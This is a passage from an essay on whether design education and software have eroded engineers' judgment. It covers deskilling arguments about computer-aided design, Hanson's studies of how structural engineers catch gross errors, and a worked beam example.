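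Rockets show how scientific principles help engineers judge a result. A rocket that throws propellant backwards gains a speed of v ln(M/m), where v is the exhaust speed, M the launch mass and m the mass left when the propellant is gone. Reaching orbit takes a gain of roughly 9 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, ln(M/m) has to be 3, so M/m is about 20 and propellant must make up about 95% of the launch mass. Suppose a computer program predicts that a single-stage rocket with the same exhaust speed will reach orbit with propellant making up only half its launch mass. Since ln 2 is about 0.7, that rocket would gain only about 2 kilometres per second, and an engineer who knows the formula can reject the prediction in a minute. This is engineering judgment in the full sense, even if the engineer has never handled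 a rocket.

Theory might also have prevented some of the disasters Ferguson describes. Pugsley thought that the Tacoma Narrows bridge might have survived if its designers had known more aerodynamics, which was developing in other fields while bridge engineers paid attention mainly to their own. The refrigerator compressors are a mixed case. A heat balance begins with a list of the ways heat can leave, so calculating one should have shown the designers that the refrigerator lacked a cooling airstream. But a former associate recalled that the chief design engineer thought nobody needed earlier experience with compressors to design a new one, which is the kind of overconfidence that critics feared engineering science would breed. General Electric's designers seem to have lacked experience and failed to use the theory properly.

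Theory is limited because an equation covers only the effects that somebody has put into it. The designer of the Three Mile Island control panel could not have learned from thermodynamics that a valve could stick.

### Design returns to the timetable

Some deans wanted design back in the curriculum almost as soon as schools dropped it. In the early 1960s Dale Corson, Cornell's dean of engineering, wanted great engineers to come into the classroom and teach students how to trade off technical and economic factors, according to *The Big Ferment in Engineering Education* in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine. The article noted that a school would probably have to pay a great engineer's salary to get one.

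Walker led the next national review, which reported in 1968, and could have used it to try to restore the balance. Instead he proposed making the master's degree the first professional qualification, which would have lengthened the course without cutting any science. Most schools rejected this and kept the four-year degree. Several, including Cornell, had tried compulsory five-year programmes, but competition from shorter courses and pressure on state budgets worked against them.

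Engineering schools therefore restored design piecemeal. The accrediting council, which became ABET in 1980, now requires engineering degrees to include a major design project, and some schools, such as the University of California, San Diego, also teach design classes with sketching and hand tools. Mathematics, science and engineering science still fill most of the degree. One reason is that universities judge engineering professors largely by the same criteria as science professors, according to *A Makeover for Engineering Education* in Issues in Science and Technology. Professors whose promotion depends on research papers have little reason to spend a term supervising students as they build machines.

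The return of design suggests that schools thought their graduates lacked something that science courses did not provide, but it is weaker evidence that earlier graduates had it. The National Academy of Engineering's *Educating the Engineer of 2020* (2005) observes that people tried to realign engineering education in almost every decade of the twentieth century. Ricketts thought students of the 1890s were too practical, while Corson's generation thought theirs were not practical enough. Because the profession is always dissatisfied with its graduates, its complaints alone are not enough to identify when graduates were getting worse.

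### Separating the two causes

The dates offer a way to separate the effects of schooling from those of software. Engineering science had spread through the schools by the mid-1960s, while Hanson puts the arrival of personal computers in engineering offices at about 1990. For some twenty years, graduates had the new scientific education but did much of their calculating by hand or on a pocket calculator. Petroski, whose account of the Hartford roof Ferguson used, belongs near the start of this group. He bought his slide rule when he entered engineering school in 1959.

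These in-between graduates could help separate the effect of the schools from the effect of software. Like Silman's generation, they calculated by hand, so if they missed more gross errors than engineers who trained before 1955, the schools would be the likely cause. Engineers who trained after 1990 had much the same scientific education but learned on software, so any further decline in catching errors would point to simulation. Neither Ferguson nor Seely makes these comparisons, and it is now too late to make them cleanly, because the oldest group has retired and the middle one has spent half its career using software. Someone could still compare examination scripts or checkers' corrections on old drawings, if enough survive. The return of design teaching would complicate even this, because a graduate of 2000 may have designed more at university than a graduate of 1968 did, while calculating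 less by hand.

The kind of error may be more revealing than the number. The turn to science cut back drawing, shop work and plant visits, but it kept hand calculation and may well have increased it, since theory courses set problems. Silman's feel for the size of an answer came from this kind of calculation, which software later took over. If both men were right about where their own judgment came from, the two changes should have damaged different abilities. An engineer who graduated in 1970 might fail to imagine a sticking valve yet notice at once that a load was ten times too large, while one who graduated in 1995 might miss both. This prediction rests on two engineers' recollections, and nobody has tested it, though in principle researchers could do so using failure records that describe the errors in detail.

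The schools' turn to science and the arrival of the computer may have worked together. Students who had learned to regard analysis as the serious part of engineering were probably readier to trust a program that did it quickly and to six significant figures. Software would then have harmed them more than engineers with a practical education, and no one could say how much of the decline each cause produced.

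A school's response should depend on which cause matters more. If it is software, Silman's four weeks without computers or calculators address the right problem, and students can do the exercises at a desk. If it is the loss of practical work, those four weeks will teach students to estimate a bending moment, but they will still need to see worn bearings and stuck valves.

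## Computer-aided design and the splitting of design work

Silman and Ferguson both traced judgment to training, so they looked mainly to schools for a remedy. Another group of critics blamed employers. They argued that managers divide skilled work so that a few people make the decisions and everyone else carries out routine steps, and that design software let managers do this to engineers too. If they were right, even a well-trained engineer would lose judgment, because the job would no longer give practice in it.

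### Thinking and doing

The theory comes from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman, a Marxist, described how factories had separated conception (working out how to do a job) from execution (doing it). This gave managers more control, because workers who understand a whole job can decide how to do it and how fast. It also saved money. If only two hours of a ten-hour job need a skilled worker, and an unskilled worker earns half as much, dividing the job cuts its cost by 40%, from ten hours of skilled pay to the equivalent of six. Braverman called this the Babbage principle, after the computing pioneer Charles Babbage.

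Braverman's main example was numerical control, in which coded instructions on a tape guide the cutting tool of a lathe or milling machine. A machinist used to read the drawing, plan the cuts and make them. Under numerical control, a programmer planned the cuts at a desk, a clerk punched the plan into tape for little more than half a machinist's pay, and an operator tended the machine. Braverman thought each of the three needed to understand much less than the machinist had.

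Braverman took his evidence mostly from trade magazines, technical books and government reports. The best of it comes from managers. The engineer who introduced numerical control at Renault wrote in 1967 that it "separates the intellectual work from the work of execution", and he meant this as praise. Braverman's most striking number, from a University of Michigan survey of companies, was that training an operator for conventional machines cost about twelve times as much as training one for numerical control. He turned this into four years of training against four months, although the ratio compared what employers spent on training, not how long it took or what operators knew.

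Braverman's argument was weakest on what happened to the machinists. A US government journal reported in 1971 that skilled machinists often became the programmers. If so, their judgment had moved from machining to programming, which fits the relocation claim. Braverman replied that employers were increasingly hiring cheaper college graduates as programmers, but he gave no figures.

Braverman expected the same to happen to engineers, but he had less evidence for it. In the 1950s the A. O. Smith Company divided the design of a new car-frame factory among its engineers by specialty and told the group leaders to "put on blinders" and ignore each other's work. Braverman admitted that the company was in a hurry. The account mentions no computer, so managers could already split up design without one. Braverman's software example was a program that designed small electric motors. An engineer entered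 the required performance on a form, and the program chose standard parts and calculated the windings. It encoded part of a designer's skill, but for a product that already consisted largely of standard parts. Braverman also cited a fall of a third in engineers' pay relative to factory wages between 1929 and 1954. That fall came before design software, and the economists he quoted attributed it to a growing supply of engineers.

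Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) reports that many sociologists of work dismissed Braverman's book and some critics accused him of nostalgia for craft work. Ferguson's account of the old engineering schools is open to a similar charge.

### Two ways to automate a lathe

Braverman conceded that nothing technical stopped machinists from doing the programming, since they already knew how to cut metal. The historian David Noble tried to explain why companies seldom let them. In 1946–47 General Electric built a machine that recorded a machinist's movements and repeated them, a method called record-playback. Numerical control, which the US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed from 1949, instead converted a mathematical description of the part into commands for the tool. According to a summary of Noble's essay *Social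 Choice in Machine Design*, the developers thought the software would be trivial because they did not know how much tacit knowledge machinists used. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms, and the military spent $62 million on development alone.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble argued that record-playback was just as promising as numerical control and that managers rejected it because it left control with skilled workers. He supported this with a history of the two methods and a study of a large General Electric plant in Massachusetts. This is better evidence than Braverman's because it shows companies choosing between two real machines, one of which depended on the worker's skill.

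It is harder to prove why managers chose as they did. In an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984), Noble cited a study in which direct labour made up about 10% of the cost of metalworking, while 80% of engineering effort went into reducing labour costs. He thought this showed that managers wanted something besides savings. But engineers may also work on labour costs because they know how to cut them. Record-playback also had technical shortcomings at first, so managers' wish for control was probably not the only reason it failed.

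Kuttner and Fallows disputed Noble's conclusions in the New York Review of Books. Kuttner, the president of a software company for machine shops, objected that the aerospace plants Noble had studied accounted for less than 10% of numerical control installations. Most of the machines were in small job shops, where he saw the opposite of deskilling. Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skill. Kuttner had a commercial interest, but if he was right about the job shops, his objection supports Noble's theory as much as it weakens it. If firms decide how the technology is used, one would expect it to produce skilled jobs in some firms and unskilled jobs in others.

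### Designers at the screen

Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist who worked in Britain, applied the argument to design offices in *Architect or Bee?* (1980). The title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, imagines a building before constructing it. Like Ferguson, Cooley highly valued the designer's imagination, but he thought management was the threat to it.

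Cooley (1987) argued in *Human Centred Systems* that nobody can divide design as neatly as enthusiasts for computer-aided design expected, with the machine taking the routine work and people keeping the creative part. Designers collect figures, judge what they mean and decide which figures they need next, and the point at which they need judgment differs from one product to another. A computer returns its figures at once, so the designer's decisions become the slow step, and an employer who has paid for expensive equipment wants it in use all day.

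Cooley's main evidence about designers included his union's finding that in some mechanical design jobs the computer raised the rate of decision making by about 1,900 (presumably per cent, which would be a twentyfold increase), but he did not explain how the decisions were counted. He also cited a 1973 conference paper by Bernholz, in which an engineer's design efficiency at a screen fell by 30–40% in the first hour and 70–80% in the second. He did not explain how the experiments measured efficiency either.

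The third concerned HARNESS, a program that let architects arrange a building only from elements already stored in the computer. Architects working for a local authority told a meeting of the British Computer Society that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years were struggling to find ordinary design work, because employers thought they had lost their skill. This shows what employers believed, but Cooley mentions no test of whether those colleagues could still solve a design problem. He called for research into whether the damage came from the method or from the way firms used it.

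### Two Scottish offices

In *The Effects of Computer Aided Draughting on Architectural Practice*, Trushell (1988) checked Cooley's claims in two architectural firms. He drew 14 indicators from Cooley's work, confirmed half of them, and found the rest wrong or ambiguous. One firm, Reiach and Hall in Edinburgh, had its own architects draw their projects on the computer. The other, Baxter Clark and Paul, set up a separate company in Glasgow, Computer Graphic Design, which mainly drew up schemes that its clients had already designed.

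The findings on pace favour Cooley. Both firms lengthened the working day to keep the computer busy, and operators in both suffered from stress. Most of them worked noticeably less well in long sessions, so the firms limited sessions to two or three hours. That fits the direction of the Bernholz result, but a firm would probably not have scheduled a third hour if efficiency had fallen by three quarters in the second. The Edinburgh architects crammed work into their sessions because they thought computer time was expensive. Trushell pointed out that the firm had already spent the money and that running costs were small, so the architects had little reason to hurry, and the pace was partly the result of an accounting mistake.

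The effect on creativity depended on the software. The Edinburgh system could not draw on a skewed grid and drew curves as strings of short straight lines, and its users felt restricted. The Glasgow system handled difficult geometry well, and its users felt freer than they had at a drawing board, where they had sometimes avoided awkward shapes.

The Glasgow company had split drawing from design, and its operators no longer met clients or visited sites. Its senior staff at first expected technicians to run the computer, because they thought the design would arrive finished. But clients often sent poor information, and the firm found that the person at the screen still had to understand buildings. At least one of the senior staff came to think that architects should do the drawing.

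The two firms differed in both software and organisation, so the study cannot separate the effects of these differences. Trushell relied on interviews because the firms kept no useful records of individual performance. He let interviewees comment on his drafts, and they got him to change "crisis" to "demands" and "awkward" to "complex". He did not test whether anyone's judgment had changed.

### Fewer drafters, and a higher average

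Other accounts suggest that average skill in design offices rose. In Gear Technology's *New Tools, Same Challenges*, a machine designer recalls that drawing rooms lost half or more of their seats within about five years, probably from 1980 to 1985, while designers remained in demand. *Survey of the Current Academic and Industrial Trends* suggests that developing a product once took a few designers and many drafters, and may now take many designers and a few drafters.

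Average skill can rise this way without anyone learning anything. If an office has four designers and twelve drafters and half the drafters leave, the share of designers goes from 25% to 40%. The designer in Gear Technology had always wanted to design machines, but he entered the trade with a T-square and pencils. If many designers started like that, the software removed much of the route into the job while making the remaining staff look more skilled.

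Drafting software also required some skills that the drawing board had not. *Mismatched metaphor*, an extensive study of people using one drafting program, found that they worked inefficiently because they treated it like a T-square and overlooked commands with no equivalent on paper. The researchers wanted to teach users to draw a detail once, combine details into groups, and then copy and change the groups. Doing this well takes planning and real skill, but it is skill in producing drawings, and someone could have plenty of it without noticing that a load was ten times too large. Salzman (1989), in *Computer-aided design*, emphasised that software could automate only part of design and drafting, so people still had to do the rest.

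### Changing the job

Ferguson described something close to Braverman's separation when he predicted in 1977 that technicians would have practical sense without authority. The refrigerator compressors seemed to confirm his prediction. He attributed the separation to what engineers had stopped learning, whereas Braverman, Cooley and Noble attribute it to how companies divide the work. On their account, a company could avoid the loss by dividing the work differently, even with the same computers.

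Cooley described two attempts to build computer systems around the user's skill. In the 1970s researchers developed a way for machinists to program machine tools by steering a simulated cutting tool on a screen with a crank or joystick. The computer recorded the movements, so the machinist needed no programming language. The method was similar to a digital version of record-playback. The control engineer Howard Rosenbrock wrote software for designing control systems, the devices that keep a process steady. It showed how stable a design was, how quickly it responded and how it coped with disturbances, and left the designer to judge the result and decide what to change. A third project, to build a whole manufacturing system around workers' skill, had just received £3.8 million from the European Economic Community.

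Large companies had shown little interest in the machinist's version. Cooley called the reason "entirely political", but he did not show that this version produced parts as cheaply, so cost may also have been a reason. Kuttner's job shops are probably better evidence that a different way of organising work can succeed, because they were ordinary businesses competing for customers.

The argument could be tested by comparing two offices with the same software and equally trained engineers, where one gives each engineer a whole job and the other divides each job into steps. If dividing the work weakens judgment, the second office should catch fewer planted errors after some years. An engineer who only enters loads may not know what load is plausible for the building, and a colleague who does may never see the entry.

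### Whole projects and separate tasks

Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, extends the argument to AI without mentioning Braverman. Prevatt is a professor of civil engineering at the University of Florida who studies how houses stand up to wind. He observes that firms increasingly treat structural engineering as a series of separate tasks, such as calculating loads, checking connections and confirming that a design meets the building code. These tasks already follow strict rules, so AI can take them over fairly easily. He sees AI as continuing a change that codes, software and concern about liability began decades earlier.

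Prevatt thinks engineers develop judgment by staying with a project, answering for the outcome and seeing what happens when site conditions differ from the assumptions. When a firm hands out the work in pieces, a young engineer's involvement ends with each piece, so the firm keeps the drawings and calculations but the engineer doesn't accumulate experience. He adds that the firm's work may look adequate for years while its engineers understand less and less. *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, a Design Council paper by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew, raises a similar concern about junior designers.

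This is a plausible account of how judgment could erode, but Prevatt offers no measurements. He relies on his own experience and informal conversations with senior engineers, and he discloses that he wrote the article with help from a large language model. His main example doesn't fit the argument very well. After a tornado hit Lubbock, Texas, in 1970, researchers worked out practical ways to make houses more resistant to extreme wind, yet American building codes and builders have still not adopted them systematically. Engineers already had the knowledge, so giving young engineers whole projects would not have solved this problem.

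The example also raises a problem for his remedy, that firms provide mentoring, responsibility and continuity in the early years. An engineer who stays with a house from the first sketch to the last inspection will learn a great deal about construction, but may wait decades to see how the design holds up in a tornado.

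## How engineers catch a badly wrong result

Many gross errors are visible in the numbers and pictures that a calculation produces. For *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2006), James Hanson, a civil engineering professor at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Indiana, asked practising structural engineers how they spot such errors and turned the answers into ten short questions. He concentrated on human error and left out rounding, the assumptions inside standard formulas and most errors of idealization, because safety factors already allow for them.

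### Testing an answer without redoing the calculation

The simplest check compares weights. The engineer adds up everything the structure carries and checks that the total matches the sum of the upward forces at the supports (the reactions) in the computer's results. For wind, the sideways forces at the base must equal the total push, and Hanson wants engineers to check this in two directions at right angles. The program balances whatever loads it receives, so a mismatch means its loads are not the ones the engineer intended. Someone may have left out a floor or mistaken kilograms for newtons. The engineer has to work out the expected weight separately, because a total copied from the program's own list of loads would contain the same mistakes.

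An order-of-magnitude estimate replaces the real problem with one that takes a minute to solve. *Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Structural Analysis Results* (Hanson, 2006) uses the example of a 30-foot roof beam next to an air-conditioning unit, where snow drifts into an uneven pile. The student adds up the snow load, 3,750 pounds, and treats it as evenly spread, at 125 pounds per foot. For an evenly loaded beam with hinged ends, the bending moment (how strongly the load bends the beam at a given point) is wL²/8 in the middle, where w is the load per unit of length and L is the span. That gives about 14,100 foot-pounds, 12% below the accurate answer of 16,000. Students also have to predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low. Here it should be too low, because spreading the snow evenly moves some of it away from the middle. If a detailed analysis gave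 a lower answer than the estimate, it would therefore be suspicious, even if the two were close.

Similarly, engineers can check sizes against rules of thumb. A steel beam's depth should be roughly 1/24 of its span, and a reinforced concrete beam's roughly 1/18. Hanson also tells engineers to ask why one beam differs from the others on its floor, and whether the main members resemble those in similar buildings.

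The deflected shape is a picture of how the structure bends, which the software exaggerates to make the movement visible. A column meant to be clamped at its base should leave the ground vertically. If it leans from the bottom, the model has a hinge there. The model also has a hinge if a beam rotates relative to a column at a joint that was meant to be rigid. The beams and frames that move most should be the ones the engineer expected to move most.

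To check the load path, the engineer draws sections through the whole building and follows a sideways load from the walls through the floors and bracing to the foundations, looking for a place where nothing passes it on. This checks the building as well as the model, because a computer model usually connects lines automatically where they meet, but on site someone has to provide the bolts.

Limiting cases help when the engineer doesn't know how stiff a joint is. Hanson advises running the analysis once with a free hinge and once with a rigid joint, then designing for the worse result.

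### One beam and two mistakes

A steel beam with a span L of 10 m carries a load w of 20 kN/m, or about two tonnes per metre. Its bending stiffness, EI, is 90,000 kN·m², where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. With hinged ends, the midspan moment is wL²/8 and the sag is 5wL⁴/(384EI). With fixed (clamped) ends, the midspan moment drops to wL²/24 and the sag to wL⁴/(384EI), but a moment of wL²/12 appears at each end. The last column of the table shows the results for the hinged beam if someone types 2 instead of 20 for the load.

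| Result | Hinged ends | Fixed ends | Hinged ends, load typed as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction at each end | 100 kN | 100 kN | 10 kN |
| Moment at midspan | 250 kN·m | 83 kN·m | 25 kN·m |
| Moment at each end | 0 | 167 kN·m | 0 |
| Sag at midspan | 29 mm | 6 mm | 3 mm |

The typing mistake is obvious from the reactions, which add up to 20 kN when the engineer knows the beam carries 200 kN. The sag doesn't reveal the mistake to someone who has not estimated it, because a sag of only 3 mm suggests a very good beam.

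If the engineer misread the drawing and believes the load is 2 kN/m, the expected total will also be 20 kN and the wrong result will pass the check. To catch the mistake, the engineer needs a sense of what things weigh. If the beam supports a strip of floor 3 m wide, 2 kN/m is the weight of a layer of concrete less than 3 cm thick, with no allowance for people standing on it.

The wrong end condition is harder to find because the forces and moments balance whether or not the ends can turn. The load is symmetrical, so each support carries half of it, 100 kN, in both cases. The moments at midspan and at one end also add up to 250 kN·m in both cases.

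The deflected shape can reveal a wrong support condition, because a hinged beam tilts at its ends and curves one way along its whole length, while a fixed beam leaves its supports level and changes curvature about 2 m from each end. But the picture only shows which condition the model contains. To know which is right, the engineer has to look at the drawing of the joint and decide whether the bolts and plates would stop the beam from turning. For this reason Hanson's list also includes checking that the connection details match the assumptions in the analysis. A rough estimate has the same limit. An engineer who expects a hinged beam will notice that 83 is only a third of the 250 they estimated, but one who wrongly believes that the ends are fixed will estimate 83 and accept the result.

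Suppose the real ends are hinged but the model has them fixed. The designer makes the beam strong enough for 167 kN·m, the largest moment in the model, but the real beam has to resist 250 kN·m. Under live load (the load from people and furniture), floors commonly have a sag limit of 1/360 of the span, which is 28 mm here. If all the load counted as live, the beam in the model would sag by about a fifth of the limit, while the real one would slightly exceed it.

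Limiting cases would protect this designer, who could use 250 kN·m for the middle and 167 kN·m for the ends without deciding how stiff the joints are. But two extreme runs are safe only if the engineer has chosen the right extremes, and these two assume that both ends are alike. With one end fixed and the other hinged, the moment at the fixed end is wL²/8, or 250 kN·m, well above 167. The reactions would then be 125 and 75 kN, so in this case the designer could detect the difference from them.

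Other errors also pass these checks. The totals still balance when the mesh is too coarse to show a local peak in stress. Sometimes the software has skipped a calculation that matters. Thomas (2009), in *If You Want it Done Right, Do it Yourself*, warns that a design program may not check for torsion (twisting) unless the user finds the option in a sub-menu. An engineer who assumes the software will mark every problem member in red could issue drawings for a whole building without learning that some beams need stiffening. Thomas recommends hand calculation partly because it makes the engineer decide which forces to check.

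### Warnings that the skill is fading

Engineers were already worrying about the loss of such habits when few had a computer on their desk. Petroski told STRUCTURE magazine (2006) that he wrote his 1985 book *To Engineer Is Human* after several embarrassing failures led some laypeople to ask whether engineers had their technology under control. According to the review *Failure As a Design Consideration* (2014), one chapter, "From Slide Rule to Computer", discusses people's willingness to trust a number more when a machine has computed it. Bookin' with Sunny's review of the book also quotes the argument that if engineers design more complex structures because they trust the computer to do what people cannot, they move further from experience and become less likely to ask the right questions.

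The Hartford roof was among the failures that prompted the book. Its design relied on an extensive computer analysis, but the roof sagged twice as far as predicted, according to Martin and Delatte's *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*. Thomas reports that the analysis assumed a dead load 20% too low and gave some members half their true unbraced length. Engineers might have caught the first mistake by comparing the reactions with a separate estimate of the roof's weight. The second mistake, like the wrong end condition in the beam, would not have changed the reactions.

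Ralph Peck, an American authority on soils and foundations, asked "Where has all the judgment gone?" in a 1980 lecture. His answer, which McRoberts (2012) quotes in his *2012 Legget Medal Award acceptance speech*, was that engineers would have neither the incentive nor the opportunity to apply their best judgment as long as they believed that "only what can be calculated constitutes engineering". The same year, T. L. Brekke gave a geomechanics conference keynote titled *Stop the Computer, I Want to Get Off* (1980). But Peck was objecting to excessive faith in calculation, which an engineer using a slide rule can also have, and Ferguson had made much the same complaint in 1977.

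Peck later described judgment in terms close to Hanson's checks. In a 1991 interview summarised in GeoPrac's *Ralph Peck on Engineering Judgement (Video)*, he said that an engineer needs a "sense of proportion", including the ability to see whether a calculated answer has the right order of magnitude. He recommended a back-of-the-envelope calculation before any complex analysis. He also described engineers who solved the wrong problem because they accepted an unrealistic limit on ground movement without asking where it came from. None of the checks on the beam would catch that mistake, since the calculation itself may be correct.

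Peck was less hostile to computers than the title of his lecture suggests. Compton (2004) asked him in *Ralph B. Peck, D.C.E* whether engineers were better or worse for having computers, and he replied "Better no doubt". He added that the danger of misuse was not negligible, and he thought engineering education put too much emphasis on computer solutions.

Brohn and Cowan (1977) gave several groups of civil engineering students two sets of simple structures and asked them to sketch the bending moment diagram for each without exact calculation. A diagram for the fixed beam, for example, should show bending one way at the ends and the other way in the middle. Someone who cannot sketch this is unlikely to notice that a computer's diagram is wrong. Brohn and Cowan concluded that the average student was less able than one should expect.

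This result fits poorly with the erosion claim. Students in 1977 had not grown up with desktop simulation, so it can hardly explain their weakness. Brohn (1983), in *The Application of Computer-Aided Learning in an Overall Self-Learning System*, also found that recent graduates lacked a qualitative grasp of structural behaviour, and proposed using computers to help teach it. He later described a 20-item test that he had used for a 15-year study, with graduates joining the engineering firm Ove Arup as the control group. Brohn (2021), in *Structural behaviour revisited*, still lamented what graduates understood and called on universities to act. These conclusions suggest that understanding was low for more than four decades, whereas erosion would require it to have fallen.

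Caprani (2010), in *Towards an Improved Teaching of Structural Behaviour*, describes a decline in undergraduates' physical intuition in recent years, but teaching could produce such a weakness without any software. Field, Burvill and Weir (2003), in *Student difficulties in structural distillation*, found that students in two major engineering courses were poor at drawing free body diagrams, which isolate one part of a structure and show every force on it. The same students had done satisfactorily in the conventional courses meant to prepare them. Field and colleagues blamed the teaching and assessment for training a narrow technique.

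Practitioners' accounts also suggest that the feel for a right answer doesn't depend on one particular tool. In *Technology is not a Substitute for Experience*, White (2019) describes reviewing designs with less experienced engineers and seeing within seconds that something is wrong. When they ask how he knows without doing the calculation, he says he just knows. Silman told almost the same story and credited the slide rule and moment distribution. White has never used a slide rule, because he started university in the first year that students had to buy a scientific calculator. He developed the feel anyway, perhaps through 36 years of practice, but worries that engineers who model everything will not. He may be right, since modelling software, unlike a calculator, doesn't leave the engineer to choose every formula.

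### What 35 engineers remembered

Hanson's interviews are valuable because he asked engineers about particular errors instead of their opinion of young engineers. Hanson and Brophy (2006) explain the method, which psychologists call the critical incident technique, in *A Procedure for Gathering Experience from Practicing Engineers*. Hanson asked each engineer to recall the last time they had found something unreasonable in a result, and then their most alarming such discovery. He followed up with questions such as what had caught their attention. He also asked about common errors and how the engineer would check for them.

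He interviewed 35 structural engineers with about one to 55 years of experience and a median of eight. He reported nine firms and 67 remembered discoveries in his 2006 reports, but ten firms and 71 discoveries in his later summary, *Blinded by the Byte*. The detailed breakdown is from 2006 and covers the 67 discoveries plus 20 common problems.

| How the engineer found the error | Cases out of 87 |
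|---|---|
| Comparison, such as a hand calculation against computer output | 23 |
| Previous experience, usually of a similar project | 22 |
| During or after construction | 14 |
| Rules of thumb | 7 |
| Following the load path | 5 |
| Other, mostly procedures | 14 |
| Could not remember | 2 |

In 28 of the 67 discoveries, engineers found errors in their own work. In the other 39, they found someone else's mistake or someone else found theirs. Hanson suspected that people prefer not to talk about their own mistakes, and many of those he interviewed spent much of their time reviewing colleagues' work. Even so, he took the numbers as support for having a second person check every design.

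The interviews cover only errors that somebody found and remembered, and memorable errors are probably larger or more embarrassing than typical ones. The engineers said they typically found at least one error a day, so the 67 in the table are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of what they catch.

Hanson counts comparison, rules of thumb and load paths as teachable skills. Together they account for 35 of the 87 cases, or 40%. In *Blinded by the Byte* he writes that engineers found two-fifths of the errors with skills that someone had taught them. The 2006 articles support only the weaker statement that such skills can be taught, because they classify how engineers found the errors but do not record where the engineers had learned to do so. An engineer may have learned to compare reactions with weight from an earlier mistake.

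In one part of the study, Hanson asked four engineers from different firms to spend about 20 hours each on a preliminary design, so that he could question them about how they had checked it. They described their designs easily, but they either struggled to say how they had reviewed them for errors or admitted that they had not. Hanson found several errors while going through the designs with them. Hanson and Brophy attribute part of the difficulty to engineers often checking without being aware of it, or forgetting how they noticed a mistake once they have fixed it. That is probably true of some checks, which makes them tacit knowledge, but it doesn't explain the errors still in the designs. These engineers presumably knew how to check, but had not done it on a design that nobody was going to build.

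Hanson (2020) returned to the interviews in *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* and drew 145 pieces of information from them. He concluded that training should emphasize comparison, and that firms should hold both designers and reviewers responsible for a design's quality.

### Lessons against years of practice

Hanson then tried to teach the checks to undergraduates. He revised a compulsory course on structural analysis at Rose-Hulman, adding answer checks to the existing example problems and opening most classes with a short challenge. Students estimated the forces in a braced frame by approximate methods, analyzed the same frame with a computer program, calculated the percentage difference and had to say whether the computer's results were reasonable. The new material took little class time. The 40-lecture course dropped two lectures on the force method,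 an exact way of solving structures with extra supports by hand, and added one on simpler structures and one on displacements.

Two successive classes took the same 30-minute final test of six multiple-choice questions. For each question, students chose the most reasonable answer and explained why it was reasonable or why the others were not. Eight practising engineers also took the test.

| Group | People | Chose the most reasonable answer | Score for the explanation |
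|---|---|---|---|
| Students before the change, 2004 | 34 | 50% | 49% |
| Students after the change, 2005 | 48 | 67% | 70% |
| Practising engineers | 8 | 92% | 72% |

On average, the first class got three questions right, the second four, and the engineers five and a half. The training raised students' scores but barely changed their confidence. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their own ability to judge results at 3.5 before the change and 3.6 after it.

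This is good evidence that some of the skill can be taught quickly, but the test was short and the study small. The classes came from different years, so they may have differed in other ways. Hanson also designed both the course and the test, and students who have practised explaining why an answer is reasonable should do better on a test of those explanations.

The engineers' score for choosing the right answer was 20 percentage points higher than their score for justifying it, while the trained students' two scores were almost the same. The course may have taught the part of the skill that people can put into words, and the remaining 25-point gap between students and engineers in choosing the answer may come from tacit knowledge acquired at work. Another possible explanation for the engineers' lower justification score is that they were busy and doing a professor a favour, so they wrote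 less than students who wanted marks in a final exam.

Later results fit the first reading. *Blinded by the Byte* reviews Hanson's 14 years of teaching the checks in the compulsory course and an advanced elective. Students in the compulsory course justified their answers almost as well as practitioners, and those in the elective did better. Both groups substantially narrowed the gap with practitioners in choosing the most reasonable answer, but he does not report that either closed it. Experience still seems to help, at least on this test.

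The scores also bear on whether judgment has eroded. The eight engineers had a median of five years' experience, so about half had started work around 2000 or later, after personal computers had reached engineering offices. For the group to average 92%, the four least experienced must have averaged at least 84%, even if the other four answered everything correctly. Engineers who started work in the software era could therefore do this well after a few years in practice, and much better than students from the traditional course. But the sample was only eight people, all but one with a master's degree, and they may have learned from senior colleagues who trained by hand. Hanson worries that the engineers who learned to find errors in long hand calculations are retiring daily.

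Hanson (2022), in a journal paper also called *Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Structural Analysis Results*, opens by saying that junior engineers increasingly place blind trust in computer results. His interviews cannot establish an increase, because he asked each engineer only once. The test also doesn't show how many errors engineers catch on an ordinary working day, because being asked for the most reasonable answer already prompts them to be suspicious. The four who did the design exercise show how much that prompt may matter.

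Planting errors in realistic designs would be a better test, and Hanson and Brophy considered something close to it: giving engineers part of a design and asking whether it was reasonable. They dropped the idea because they thought an engineer would need to know the project's purpose, conditions and design philosophy to judge a part, and preparing that background for many small cases would take too long. Their objection supports Prevatt's case for keeping engineers on whole projects. A fair test of erosion would also be slow, because each engineer would have to spend days getting to know a building before looking for its mistakes.

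## Choosing the idealization, mesh and boundary conditions

Hanson's checks apply after the computer has produced an answer. Errors of idealization arise earlier, when the analyst decides what the model should contain, and supporters of the relocation claim think judgment now matters most at that stage. Iain MacLeod, who taught structural engineering at the University of Strathclyde, writes in *Modern structural analysis* (2005) that the main difficulty used to be solving the equations and is now developing the model. At its strongest, the claim is that every simulation depends on a long series of decisions, and that the software accepts almost any combination of them but cannot determine which one resembles the real object.

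### From the object to the model

Even a small product involves many such decisions. Nerenst, Ebro and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring barriers for the use of FEA-based variation simulation*, modelled a glass canister to find out whether its aluminium cap, which presses a layer of rubber against the opening, would seal it well enough. They modelled only a 10-degree slice, which assumes that every slice behaves alike and so cannot represent a crooked cap. They chose a material law that lets the aluminium bend permanently and another that makes the rubber's resistance depend on time. They held the top of the cap still and moved the glass. They also defined contact between the parts, which could otherwise pass through one another in the simulation. They set the friction coefficient at 0.1, so a part starts to slide once the sideways force exceeds a tenth of the force pressing the surfaces together.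 If the true value were 0.2, sliding would take twice as much sideways force and the calculated seal would be wrong.

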